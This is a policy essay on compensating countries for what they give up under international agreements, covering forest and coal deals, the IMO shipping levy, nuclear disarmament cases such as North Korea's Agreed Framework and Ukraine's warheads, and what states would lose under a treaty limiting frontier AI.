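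In 2022 the oil company Hess agreed to buy 37.5 million forest carbon credits from Guyana for at least $750 million over ten years, or at least $20 a tonne. This suggests that Guyana could have negotiated more than the $5 a tonne it accepted earlier, though Hess also wanted good relations with a government that had licensed it to drill offshore.

### Paying by the hectare

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched in November 2025, would pay countries about $4 a year for every hectare of forest still standing, provided they clear less than 0.5% of their forest a year. For each hectare cleared, a country would lose the payment on at least 100 hectares. The payments don't depend on a prediction of how much forest would otherwise disappear.

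A country with 10 million hectares would earn $40 million a year. Clearing 20,000 hectares would reduce that by $8 million, or $400 per hectare cleared, to $32 million. As in Guyana, the government bears the penalty while whoever clears the land keeps the profit, so the scheme works only if governments can control what happens in their forests. At least a fifth of the money is supposed to go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, but ranchers and loggers have no guaranteed share.

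The payments would come from investment returns. Governments and charities would put in $25 billion, private investors would lend another $100 billion, and the fund would buy higher-yielding bonds, mainly from developing countries. If it earned three percentage points more than it owed its backers, it would have $3.75 billion a year, enough to pay for about 940 million hectares. But forest countries would be paid last, so in a bad year for bonds they could protect all their forest and still receive less than they expected.

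Pledges had reached only about $6.7 billion by the end of the COP30 climate conference. If private lenders supplied four times that amount and the fund earned the same margin, it would have about $1 billion a year to distribute. The largest pledge, Norway's $3 billion, depends on other governments contributing enough. Brazil and Indonesia have promised $1 billion each, so two of the fund's main financiers are countries that also expect compensation from it.

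### Can a loan be compensation?

Countries that burn coal have mostly been offered loans, whereas forest countries received grants. In 2021 a group of rich governments and the EU promised South Africa $8.5 billion to help it move away from coal. The deal was called a Just Energy Transition Partnership, "just" because it was meant to protect workers and coal regions. Indonesia and Vietnam signed similar partnerships in 2022, with about half of the money expected from private lenders. The grant figures below are approximate and come from each country's first investment plan.

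| | Headline offer | Grants | Grants as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $8.5 billion | $330 million | 4% |
| Indonesia | $20 billion | $300 million | 1.5% |
| Vietnam | $15.5 billion | $320 million | 2% |

South Africa said it needed about $98 billion over five years. That figure is for investment, not losses. A loan is a sensible way to fund a wind farm, which can repay much of its cost by selling electricity, but replacing a miner's lost wages or a town's lost taxes generates no income to repay a loan.

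When a country gets a cheap loan, only the interest it saves counts as compensation. France and Germany each lent South Africa €300 million in 2022. If South Africa would otherwise have paid 9% interest and got one of these loans at 3%, it would save €18 million in the first year. It could give that €18 million to coal workers and be no worse off than if it had borrowed at 9%, but it would still have to repay the €300 million.

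Little of the money was meant for the people who would lose their work. South Africa's plan allotted only about $50 million of the $8.5 billion to skills, social support and new industries in places that depend on coal. Most of the rest was for electricity infrastructure. In October 2022, the state electricity company, Eskom, closed the old Komati plant in Mpumalanga, the province with most of the country's coal power stations. Eskom found other posts for its permanent staff, but contract workers and local shops had no such protection. The new businesses meant to replace the plant came late or not at all.

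Komati's closure became an argument against closing more plants. The mining unions and the energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, were already hostile to closures, and voters were living with daily power cuts. The South African government has since let three other old plants run until 2030. In Indonesia, the plan to retire the Cirebon-1 coal plant seven years early was meant to show how the partnership could work, but the government dropped it in December 2025.

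The lenders were also unreliable. The United States left all three partnerships in early 2025. South Africa lost about $1 billion of promised support, of which $56 million was grants and the rest possible commercial investment. Its total, which other lenders had by then raised to $13.8 billion, fell to $12.8 billion. The American share of the other two deals was more than $3 billion, mostly commercial loans. Indonesian officials said little more than $1 billion of the promised $20 billion had been approved or paid out by then, and Vietnam had received very little. These totals mix grants, loans and guarantees, so even a complete figure for the money paid out would overstate the compensation.

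### The fund for states hurt by a shipping charge

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has tried to build compensation into a binding rule. Under the net-zero framework it approved in April 2025, ships that burn dirty fuel would pay $100 or $380 a tonne for emissions above set limits. The money would go into a fund, which the IMO says would reward cleaner ships, help developing countries with the transition, and reduce the harm to vulnerable states such as small islands and the least developed countries.

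These states expect to lose because they import much of what they use from far away. Lloyd's List reports that UNCTAD, the UN trade agency, estimated that measures of this kind would lower GDP in 2050 by up to 0.4% in the least developed countries, 0.22% in developing countries and 0.12% in developed ones, before counting any money from the fund. A least developed country with a GDP of $20 billion could lose $80 million a year. These estimates cover only the cost of compliance, because UNCTAD did not model the benefits of slowing climate change, according to Islands Business' *Key UN report lends weight to Pacific plan for shipping emissions levy*.

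The framework promised no state a particular sum. Researchers at UCL (2025) concluded that the expected revenue was too small to both reward clean fuels and support developing countries, so the two would compete for it. The draft also confined spending to the energy transition in shipping. On a narrow reading, the fund could pay for new fuel tanks in an island's port but could not compensate the island for higher rice prices. Several vulnerable states and shipping industry groups had jointly proposed clearer rules on who would benefit, with the aim of leaving "no State, and no seafarer" behind (International Chamber of Shipping, *Proposed draft amendments to MARPOL Annex VI on revenue disbursement purposes*, 2025).

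Unlike the other deals, the framework does not need every state's consent. Adoption takes two-thirds of the votes cast by the 108 parties to the relevant treaty annex, so 37 could block it if all of them voted. After adoption, it could still be stopped by objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage. Otherwise it would bind every party that had not formally objected. A small island state that expects to lose therefore has little power to demand payment.

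The states that stopped the framework had no claim on the fund for losses it would cause them. In April 2025, 63 countries had voted for the framework and 16 oil-producing states against it (Schuler, 2025, *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern as IMO Postpones Global Shipping Carbon Tax*). Before the adoption vote in October, the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against supporters, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*. Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year delay, which needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Some of April's supporters voted for the delay, and Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). The 49 votes against delay were 46% of those cast, well short of two-thirds.

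A year later, the IMO's environment committee met in London until 4 December 2026 but did not reconvene the session at which states could have adopted the framework. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that several delegations raised a new objection, that the treaty annex does not allow mandatory contributions. States agreed only on an outline for a new text. According to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), they will negotiate the text in April 2027, and the rules would take effect in 2029, with the first compliance period in 2030. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead of a charge.

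The compromise may hurt the states that the fund was supposed to protect. According to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, one weaker version would guarantee less money for vulnerable countries, and adoption is not expected before October 2027. Tuvalu has threatened to take the matter to international courts. Cutting the fund is an easy way to win over opponents who dislike the charge, because the poorest states can't block the result.

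### The deals compared

These deals differ too much to show whether compensation works in general, and they don't show what the same governments would have done without an offer of money. They do show that a payment can be only loosely connected to a loss. Ecuador and Guyana estimated what they would give up, but the payments depended on what others were willing to spend. Norway came closest to paying what it had promised, but it was a single rich donor that had promised a modest amount and could stop paying whenever the results were disappointing.

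The payments also rarely reached the people who could make a deal fail. Brazilian farmers, Guyanese miners and South African coal workers all had reasons to resist, and paying their governments left most of those reasons in place. Paying these groups directly might have helped, but it would have meant paying some people to obey the law.

| Deal | Loss claimed | Promised | Paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
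| Yasuní-ITT | $7.2 billion in revenue | $3.6 billion sought, little of it pledged | $13.3 million | Drilling from 2016; still producing in 2026 despite the 2023 vote |
| Norway and Brazil | None calculated; $5 a tonne | Up to $1 billion | About $1.2 billion by 2019 | Clearing fell, rose under Bolsonaro, then fell again |
| Norway and Guyana | About $580 million a year | Up to $250 million in total | About $190 million by 2015 | Clearing stayed low but passed the first limit |
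| Tropical Forest Forever Facility | None calculated; about $4 a hectare each year | $25 billion sought from sponsors, $6.7 billion pledged by the end of COP30 | Nothing at its launch | Too early to judge |
| Coal partnerships with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam | Investment needs, such as $98 billion for South Africa | $44 billion, about 2% of it grants | A small part, mostly loans | Some coal closures delayed or dropped; the United States left |
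| Shipping framework | Up to 0.4% of GDP in 2050 for the least developed countries | A share of the fund, with no fixed sum | Nothing | Not adopted; new text due in April 2027 |

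## When the thing given up is military power: nuclear precedents

Ecuador could still drill for oil when donors failed to pay, but a state that has handed over its last nuclear warhead has no such fallback. It has lost something that money may not replace, along with some of the power it would need to make the other parties keep their promises.

### Losing ground to a rival

A weapon's value depends partly on what other states have. If North and East each own 100 missiles and East scraps 40, North gains an advantage without building anything, and paying East $10 billion does not remove that advantage. East could spend the money on other weapons until it caught up, but then North would have paid for East to rearm. If both states scrapped 40 missiles, neither would gain an advantage over the other, though both would be weaker relative to any third state that kept its own.

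European powers used to offset some of these losses through a diplomatic practice called "compensation", which the political scientist James Fearon describes in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. A state that had gained territory let its rivals make gains too, which gave them less reason to attack it before it grew stronger.

### A promise the stronger side need not keep

Fearon mainly asks why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One reason, which he calls a commitment problem, is that no authority can force states to honour a bargain, so a state that becomes stronger through a deal cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. This can happen even when neither side is greedy or misinformed.

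In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more concessions. This led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides had clearly wished to avoid.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when such bargains fail. The following example adapts his model to disarmament. Suppose North and East both claim a gas field that earns $100 billion a year. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of that income, and the winner would take the rest. East has a strategic technology that improves its chance of winning. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

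| | East keeps the technology | East gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| East's chance of winning a war | 60% | 20% |
| What East can expect from fighting | 54 | 18 |
| What North can expect from fighting | 36 | 72 |

At present East can expect 54 from fighting, so North has to leave it at least that much. Suppose they divide the income of 100 so that East gets 54 and North gets 46. North would be willing to pay up to 20 a year to end the danger from East's technology. If East gave up the technology in return for 60 of the 100, East would gain 6 and North would gain 14.

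But once East has disarmed, North can expect 72 from fighting and has no reason to settle for 40. The most it can credibly promise East is therefore 28 a year. East would do better if North paid in advance. Suppose disarming takes a year, and both states value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Keeping the technology, which gives East 54 a year for ever, is then worth 540 today. If North handed over the whole 100 in the first year and 28 in every later year, the offer would be worth only 352 to East. East would refuse, even though a binding promise of 60 a year would leave both states better off.

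To persuade East, North would have to pay 288 in the first year, nearly three times the yearly income in dispute. Escrow could protect the payment until East had disarmed, but North would still have to raise the money.

Disarming in smaller steps can help. Powell reports Fearon's proof that two states need not fight over a source of power if each small concession changes their chances in war only slightly. East could therefore dismantle a little each year and stop if the payments stopped. Bargaining can break down, however, when a single step changes those chances a great deal. This makes gradual disarmament harder with nuclear weapons, because a few warheads may deter an attack about as well as a hundred, so giving up the last few could be a large step.

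*Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) applies the argument to states that have not yet built a bomb. Spaniel finds that rivals can credibly pay such a state not to build one, because it can start building if they stop paying. If the state expects to lose that ability, it has reason to build now, since its rivals will stop paying once it can no longer build. On this view, the payments are safest while the state can still threaten to build, but the payers want to end that threat.

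### North Korea's reactors

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme, and the United States offered to replace the energy North Korea would give up. The programme included a working 5-megawatt reactor, two larger ones under construction, and a partly built plant for separating plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. North Korea would get two modern light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making bomb material, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. Until the first of these was ready, North Korea would also receive heavy fuel oil, starting with smaller deliveries in 1995 and then rising to 500,000 tons a year.

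The *Agreed Framework* (1994) describes the oil as a way to "offset the energy foregone due to the freeze". The Defense Intelligence Agency's *North Korea* (1995) lists the reactors whose output the oil was meant to replace, one working and two unfinished (50 and 200 megawatts). The quantities match fairly well. A ton of heavy fuel oil produces roughly 4 megawatt-hours of electricity, so 500,000 tons would produce about 2 million. The three reactors, running all year, would have produced about 2.2 million.

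This is close to the restoration rule, though with a generous baseline. Only the 5-megawatt reactor was working in 1994, so almost all the oil made up for electricity that North Korea had not yet begun to produce. The new reactors would have gone well beyond restoration, with nearly eight times the capacity of the old ones.

North Korea was, however, to repay the investment in the reactors over 20 years, according to Asia Economy's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*. If it repaid the estimated cost of $4.6 billion in equal yearly instalments without interest, and would otherwise have paid 5% a year to borrow the money, the arrangement was worth about $1.7 billion to it, before counting any benefit from the electricity.

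The United States, Japan and South Korea set up an organisation called KEDO in 1995 to carry out the deal. South Korea took on 70% of the cost of the reactors, Japan $1 billion and the European Union 75 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States was responsible for funding the oil, and the Congressional Research Service puts its total payments to KEDO at $403.7 million.

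Construction ran years late. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, and by November the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that they would not be finished until well after 2010. North Korea did not have to dismantle anything in the meantime, because the framework had put off dismantlement and special inspections of suspected nuclear waste sites for at least five years.

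The deal collapsed within a few months. In October 2002 the United States disclosed that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped its oil deliveries from that December. North Korea then expelled the international inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted its frozen plants. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and abandoned them in May 2006, when they were about a third complete. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

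The two sides disagree about who broke the agreement. KEDO blames North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to do what the reactor contract required. The freeze covered only the plutonium plants, but North Korea had also promised to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and take steps to implement a declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. North Korea complained that the reactors were far behind schedule and that the United States remained hostile. By May 2003, the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed ending the framework as a main element of American policy.

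Secret enrichment seems the more serious breach, because it undermined the purpose of the deal. But Washington could have continued the oil shipments while it negotiated, and stopping them removed North Korea's most immediate reason to keep the plutonium plants closed.

The oil replaced lost energy for several years, and the freeze on those plants lasted about eight. But the oil could not replace the security that a bomb might give. The United States had promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, but North Korea would still have had to trust a much stronger adversary. Keeping the old plants intact gave North Korea some protection against non-payment, as Spaniel's argument would suggest, but also allowed it to resume making plutonium quickly once the deal failed. South Korea, which had spent $1.146 billion on the reactors, had no similar protection.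 KEDO sends North Korea a claim for damages every year. North Korea has replied only once, in 2011, when it called the claim an "unfair act".

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had more nuclear weapons on its territory than Britain, France and China combined, according to Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Kyiv, in the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process* (2009). In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send all the warheads to Russia for elimination.

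The three governments valued the warheads partly for their highly enriched uranium, which Russia could dilute into fuel for power stations. As a first instalment, Russia promised Ukraine fuel assemblies containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, while Ukraine sent Russia at least 200 warheads. Russia also agreed to write off some of Ukraine's oil and gas debt to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the shorter-range weapons it had given up in 1992. The United States helped pay for dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers.

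This part of the bargain worked. Ukraine received reactor fuel, and the last warheads left in June 1996. The two sides exchanged fuel for warheads in stages, so neither had to trust the other much. The fuel also kept its value whatever Russia did later.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. But Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine. American officials had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The United States and Britain have since sent weapons and money, but the memorandum did not entitle Ukraine to a particular amount of either.

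Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* lists security assurances, payment for uranium and dismantling aid among the things Ukraine received in return for giving up its warheads. Ukraine could use or spend the payment and the aid, but the value of the assurances depended on how Russia, which had taken the warheads, would later behave. Ukraine had less power to influence that behavior once the warheads were gone.

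It is hard to say how much security Ukraine gave up, because it had the warheads but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have gained control, at considerable expense and against Russian and American opposition. If it would have succeeded, it gave up a future deterrent, for which no amount of reactor fuel was adequate compensation. Otherwise, it gave up only a bargaining chip.

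A later proposal by Beebe and Lieven (2025) would have Ukraine rely on its own army to replace the security it lost. Ukraine would stay out of NATO, and Russia would accept a Ukrainian force that the West arms and trains, strong enough to deter "any new invasion". Other countries could take back a promise of protection more easily than they could take away Ukraine's army, but the army would still depend on foreign parliaments for supplies. The proposal might also bar Ukraine from having long-range missiles.

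### Civil nuclear aid for states without the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extends a similar exchange to nearly every state, and some proposals for an AI treaty take it as a model. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons for now, while the other members promise not to acquire any. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can.

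Only a few states, among them India, Israel and Pakistan, have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the offer of civil technology may not be why the others did. Many had no interest in a bomb, relied on an ally that had one, or were under pressure to sign. Some evidence also suggests that suppliers did not reserve their help for states that had renounced weapons. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examines more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Its results fit the explanation that suppliers were pursuing political interests, such as stronger ties with particular countries, and give very little support to the explanation that they were promoting non-proliferation. A state that could get reactors without joining had little reason to join for the sake of reactors. But the study is about who received aid, and some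 states may still have joined because they hoped for it.

A more serious worry is that the aid helped states build the weapons they had promised not to build. A country that trains nuclear engineers to run a power station also has people who could work on a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that states receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This held even for aid that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

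In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972, a form of aid more closely tied to the treaty's bargain. They found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their explanation is that such help lowers the cost of a weapons programme.

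It is hard to tell how much of this the aid caused, because a government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for fuel-cycle technology. Hymans (2011) even argues, partly from the history of Yugoslavia, that civil cooperation may often hold back weapons programmes in developing countries. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that governments expected nuclear energy to spread the bomb, so they introduced policies to prevent it, and those policies may have made the prediction look wrong. Aid could therefore have made bombs easier to build while outside pressure kept most states from building them.

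Suppliers have since tried to restrict enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for a bomb as well as fuel for a reactor. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers in 2004 to stop selling it to states that did not already have it, but they could not agree. The Obama administration then tried to restrict it through separate agreements with individual countries. These efforts make sense as a way to prevent proliferation, but a state that gave up weapons decades ago and expected full access to civil technology can see them as an attempt to reduce its compensation after it has kept its side of the bargain.

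Article IV was meant to protect access to nuclear energy, so it did nothing about the advantage of the five states that kept their weapons. Article VI requires members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but all five still have nuclear arsenals more than fifty years later. The treaty was better at protecting states from falling behind neighbours that also joined. Argentina and Brazil, longtime rivals, both joined in the 1990s, so neither had to give up the option of a bomb while the other kept it. Ukraine, by contrast, joined in 1994 while neighbouring Russia was allowed to keep its weapons.

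## Who would lose under an agreement to limit frontier AI

Under an agreement to limit frontier AI, states would mainly give up systems that nobody has built yet, whereas Ukraine gave up existing warheads. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement requires this. Governments lose little by keeping the promises they have made so far, so they have not had to pay each other to make them.

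### What governments and companies have promised

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, which Trump's officials call "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

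The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said after the meeting that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the trip as producing mostly agreements to keep talking.

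Companies have also made promises. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Later that month, Anthropic and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises cover how companies supervise their models and do not limit how powerful the models may become.

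Other governments have less influence. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which states agreed to create in 2024, gives them a place to talk but no power to limit anyone's AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on common rules during Britain's presidency. Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa* (2026) reports that the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and that Burnham thinks safety measures cannot wait that long. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, he would also need American and Chinese approval.

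### What each state would give up

How much a state would lose depends on what the agreement limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually detailed draft of such an agreement. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop progress towards AI much smarter than humans until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades.

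Their draft would ban new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so its makers could not do a training run of that size again. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's AI.

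The table separates what states would lose under such an agreement from disadvantages they already have.

| State | Loss under the agreement | Existing disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The leader (the United States) | The chance to extend its lead | None comparable |
| The closest rival (China) | The chance to catch up | Limited access to advanced chips |
| Middle powers | The option of building their own frontier systems | Dependence on foreign systems |
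| Chip-making states | Sales of chips and chip-making machines | Sales that export controls already prevent |
| Poorer states | Benefits that arrive later or cost more | Few computers and unreliable internet access |

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped on the same day, the United States would still have the better models at first, but it would lose whatever it expected to gain by using its lead. That loss might be very small if China was about to catch up anyway, or very large if AI systems were about to take over AI research and turn a six-month lead into a much larger one.

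China, by contrast, is behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says it is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and an agreement would take that chance away. China faces American chip controls with or without an agreement, so lifting them would be a side payment rather than the return of something the agreement had taken. But a limit that froze both countries where they stood would also prolong the effects of those controls, and China could reasonably count that as a loss.

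The American and Chinese governments may both overestimate what they would give up by joining an agreement. Suppose the winner of the race would earn $100 billion a year. Suppose also that under an agreement the two countries could develop the same technology safely and share that income, and that the delay would cost them nothing. If American officials think they have a 70% chance of winning and Chinese officials think they have a 45% chance, the Americans expect $70 billion a year from racing and the Chinese expect $45 billion. These add up to $115 billion, so no division of the $100 billion can satisfy both.

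Suppose both believe there is a 20% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. They expect 56 and 36 from racing, or 92 together, so a deal is possible. At a 10% chance of disaster, they would expect 103.5 together, slightly too much for a deal. This calculation includes only the income lost in a disaster. If the two governments also counted the people it would kill, they might accept a deal at a far lower risk.

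Middle powers would mostly give up the option of developing frontier AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) names the United States and China as the main frontier AI states, but says companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates are trying to reach the frontier too. A government with a company already training large models would have a fairly clear loss. One that only hopes to fund such a company has a much weaker claim to compensation, and could announce a programme just to be paid for cancelling it.

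Some middle powers might even gain, because a limit would stop the leaders from moving further ahead of countries that could never have caught up. These countries may instead object to who makes the decisions. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and other states join the council only if their power or their leverage over AI development makes them important enough.

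Losses to chip-making states are the easiest to estimate, because companies record their orders and profit margins. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands makes machines needed to produce them. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, though running existing models would still require many. Sales to China are already limited, and chip makers could not attribute sales they were already missing to a later agreement. Bessent says that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, is already the most advanced one China can buy, and that China has ordered few of them.

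Most poorer states have no frontier programme to stop, so they would give up almost nothing by complying. They could still lose if limits in richer countries delayed cheap AI medical assistants or better crop forecasts. They would bear this loss whether or not they signed, as oil exporters do when their customers use less oil. Other states therefore have little need to pay them to join, and the case for compensating them rests mainly on fairness.

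Nobody knows how large that loss would be. Dennis and colleagues report that some economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, while others want governments to prepare for automation that raises it dramatically within a decade. Poorer countries also lack many things for reasons unrelated to an agreement. If an agreement delays a useful medical system from 2030 to 2035, a country loses five years of use, but clinics without electricity or internet access would not have used the system anyway.

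Within each state, AI companies and their investors would bear much of the cost. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose would hurt industry and financial markets. Paying the government may not end opposition from the firms that have to stop, as with coal companies.

### What the proposals offer in return

Proposals for an AI agreement mostly promise benefits without estimating losses, so it is hard to tell whether the benefits would make up for the losses. Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" for any effort to help other countries gain from AI sooner or more fully. They find three motives for it: faster growth in poorer countries, more control for those countries over their own technology, and the foreign policy aims of the states that lead in AI. Only the last could involve offering benefits in return for joining an agreement or obeying its rules.

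A leading state could compensate others by sharing the means of building AI, such as chips, data and skilled people, by letting them use finished systems, or by giving them part of the income. A country that wants medical advice in rural clinics needs a finished system, and probably money for internet connections first. Access to finished systems does little for France, whose people already have it and whose companies want to build their own. Money could make up for a chip maker's lost profits, but not easily for the loss of a military advantage over a rival.

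Dennis and colleagues focus mostly on low- and middle-income countries, defined as those with a national income per person of $14,005 or less in 2023. Many of the states that would give up most are richer than that. A benefit-sharing programme could therefore help poor countries a great deal and still give France or Taiwan no reason to join. Dennis and colleagues also recommend starting at once with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure. These projects are sensible development aid, but money that a country receives whatever it does about AI does not compensate it for complying.

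Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) ties benefits more closely to obligations. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civil nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. This resembles the exchange in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposal would do most for states that would otherwise get little from AI, and less for China, which has advanced systems of its own and wants better ones.

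Under the Secure Chips Agreement that Haydn Belfield proposed in 2025, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Whether this incentive is a reward or a threat depends on what the state could buy before. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the American rule of November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. If Malaysia later joined an agreement and no longer needed the licences, it would be better off than under the November rule but no better off than in October, so measured against October it would have received no compensation.

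In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues combine rewards with penalties. They expect most states to join because the United States and China are so influential and because other governments will come to understand the danger. They would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then turn to economic sanctions if those offers failed. Members could also disrupt the AI development of a state that went ahead anyway. If a state joined under such pressure, its consent would not show that it had been compensated.

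The two leaders would get no payment, but each could check that the other was complying, and both would avoid the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and at that level of risk almost any government should be willing to give up a six-month lead. But a government that puts the risk at one in 100,000 may see the same agreement as a large loss. The draft lists the lost lead and the forgone benefits among the agreement's disadvantages, but these will look worth accepting only to governments that share Scher and colleagues' view of the risk.

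An agreement could also limit development only when a danger appears. The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025 would put large training runs under close supervision. A network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models, could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. States would give up much less when they signed, which should make the treaty easier to join.

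The cost of a pause that might never happen would be harder to compensate in advance, however. If a pause would cost a state $50 billion and has a 20% chance of happening, the state's expected loss is $10 billion. A payment of $10 billion at signing would leave it $40 billion short if the pause came, and it might then refuse to stop. A promise to pay $50 billion if the institutes order a pause, and nothing otherwise, would be safer and would work like an insurance policy. The payers should not control the tests, because they would save money if the institutes found nothing wrong.

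### Objections to sharing the benefits

Sharing AI could spread the abilities an agreement is supposed to contain. Dennis and colleagues accept that wider access could put dangerous systems in more hands, or make competition between developers less safe. Civil nuclear aid may have had a similar effect by training people who could later work on nuclear weapons.

The danger depends largely on what a state shares. Money for schools doesn't give anyone a more dangerous model, although a government could use the money it saves to buy chips. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and cut them off, but it can't take back a model it has published. Chips are somewhere in between, because they can stay in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access to chips at first. They hope to later use tamper-resistant devices on the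 chips that show whether someone is training a new model or only running an existing one. These devices still need development, so for now this safeguard depends on letting inspectors in.

The safest kinds of sharing also create the most dependence. If a hospital relies on a system run by a foreign company, that company's government can threaten to switch the system off. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker states into policies against their own interests. A country might accept this dependence in return for better hospitals, but such sharing would be poor compensation for a state that joined partly to gain more control over its technology.

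A country that can choose between American and Chinese AI systems is harder to threaten with a loss of access. In July 2026, China agreed on AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI, which users can run on their own machines. But if the two powers ran an agreement together, they might stop competing to supply other countries. Poorer states would then need their access written into the treaty, preferably with a supply that no single member could cut off.

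Even if companies sell AI everywhere, states would still need to share its benefits. ChatGPT and its main competitors were already available in most countries when Dennis and colleagues wrote, and software does spread more easily than machinery. But people without a computer or a reliable connection gain little from these services, and companies have no reason to replace the income that a chip-making state loses by obeying an agreement.

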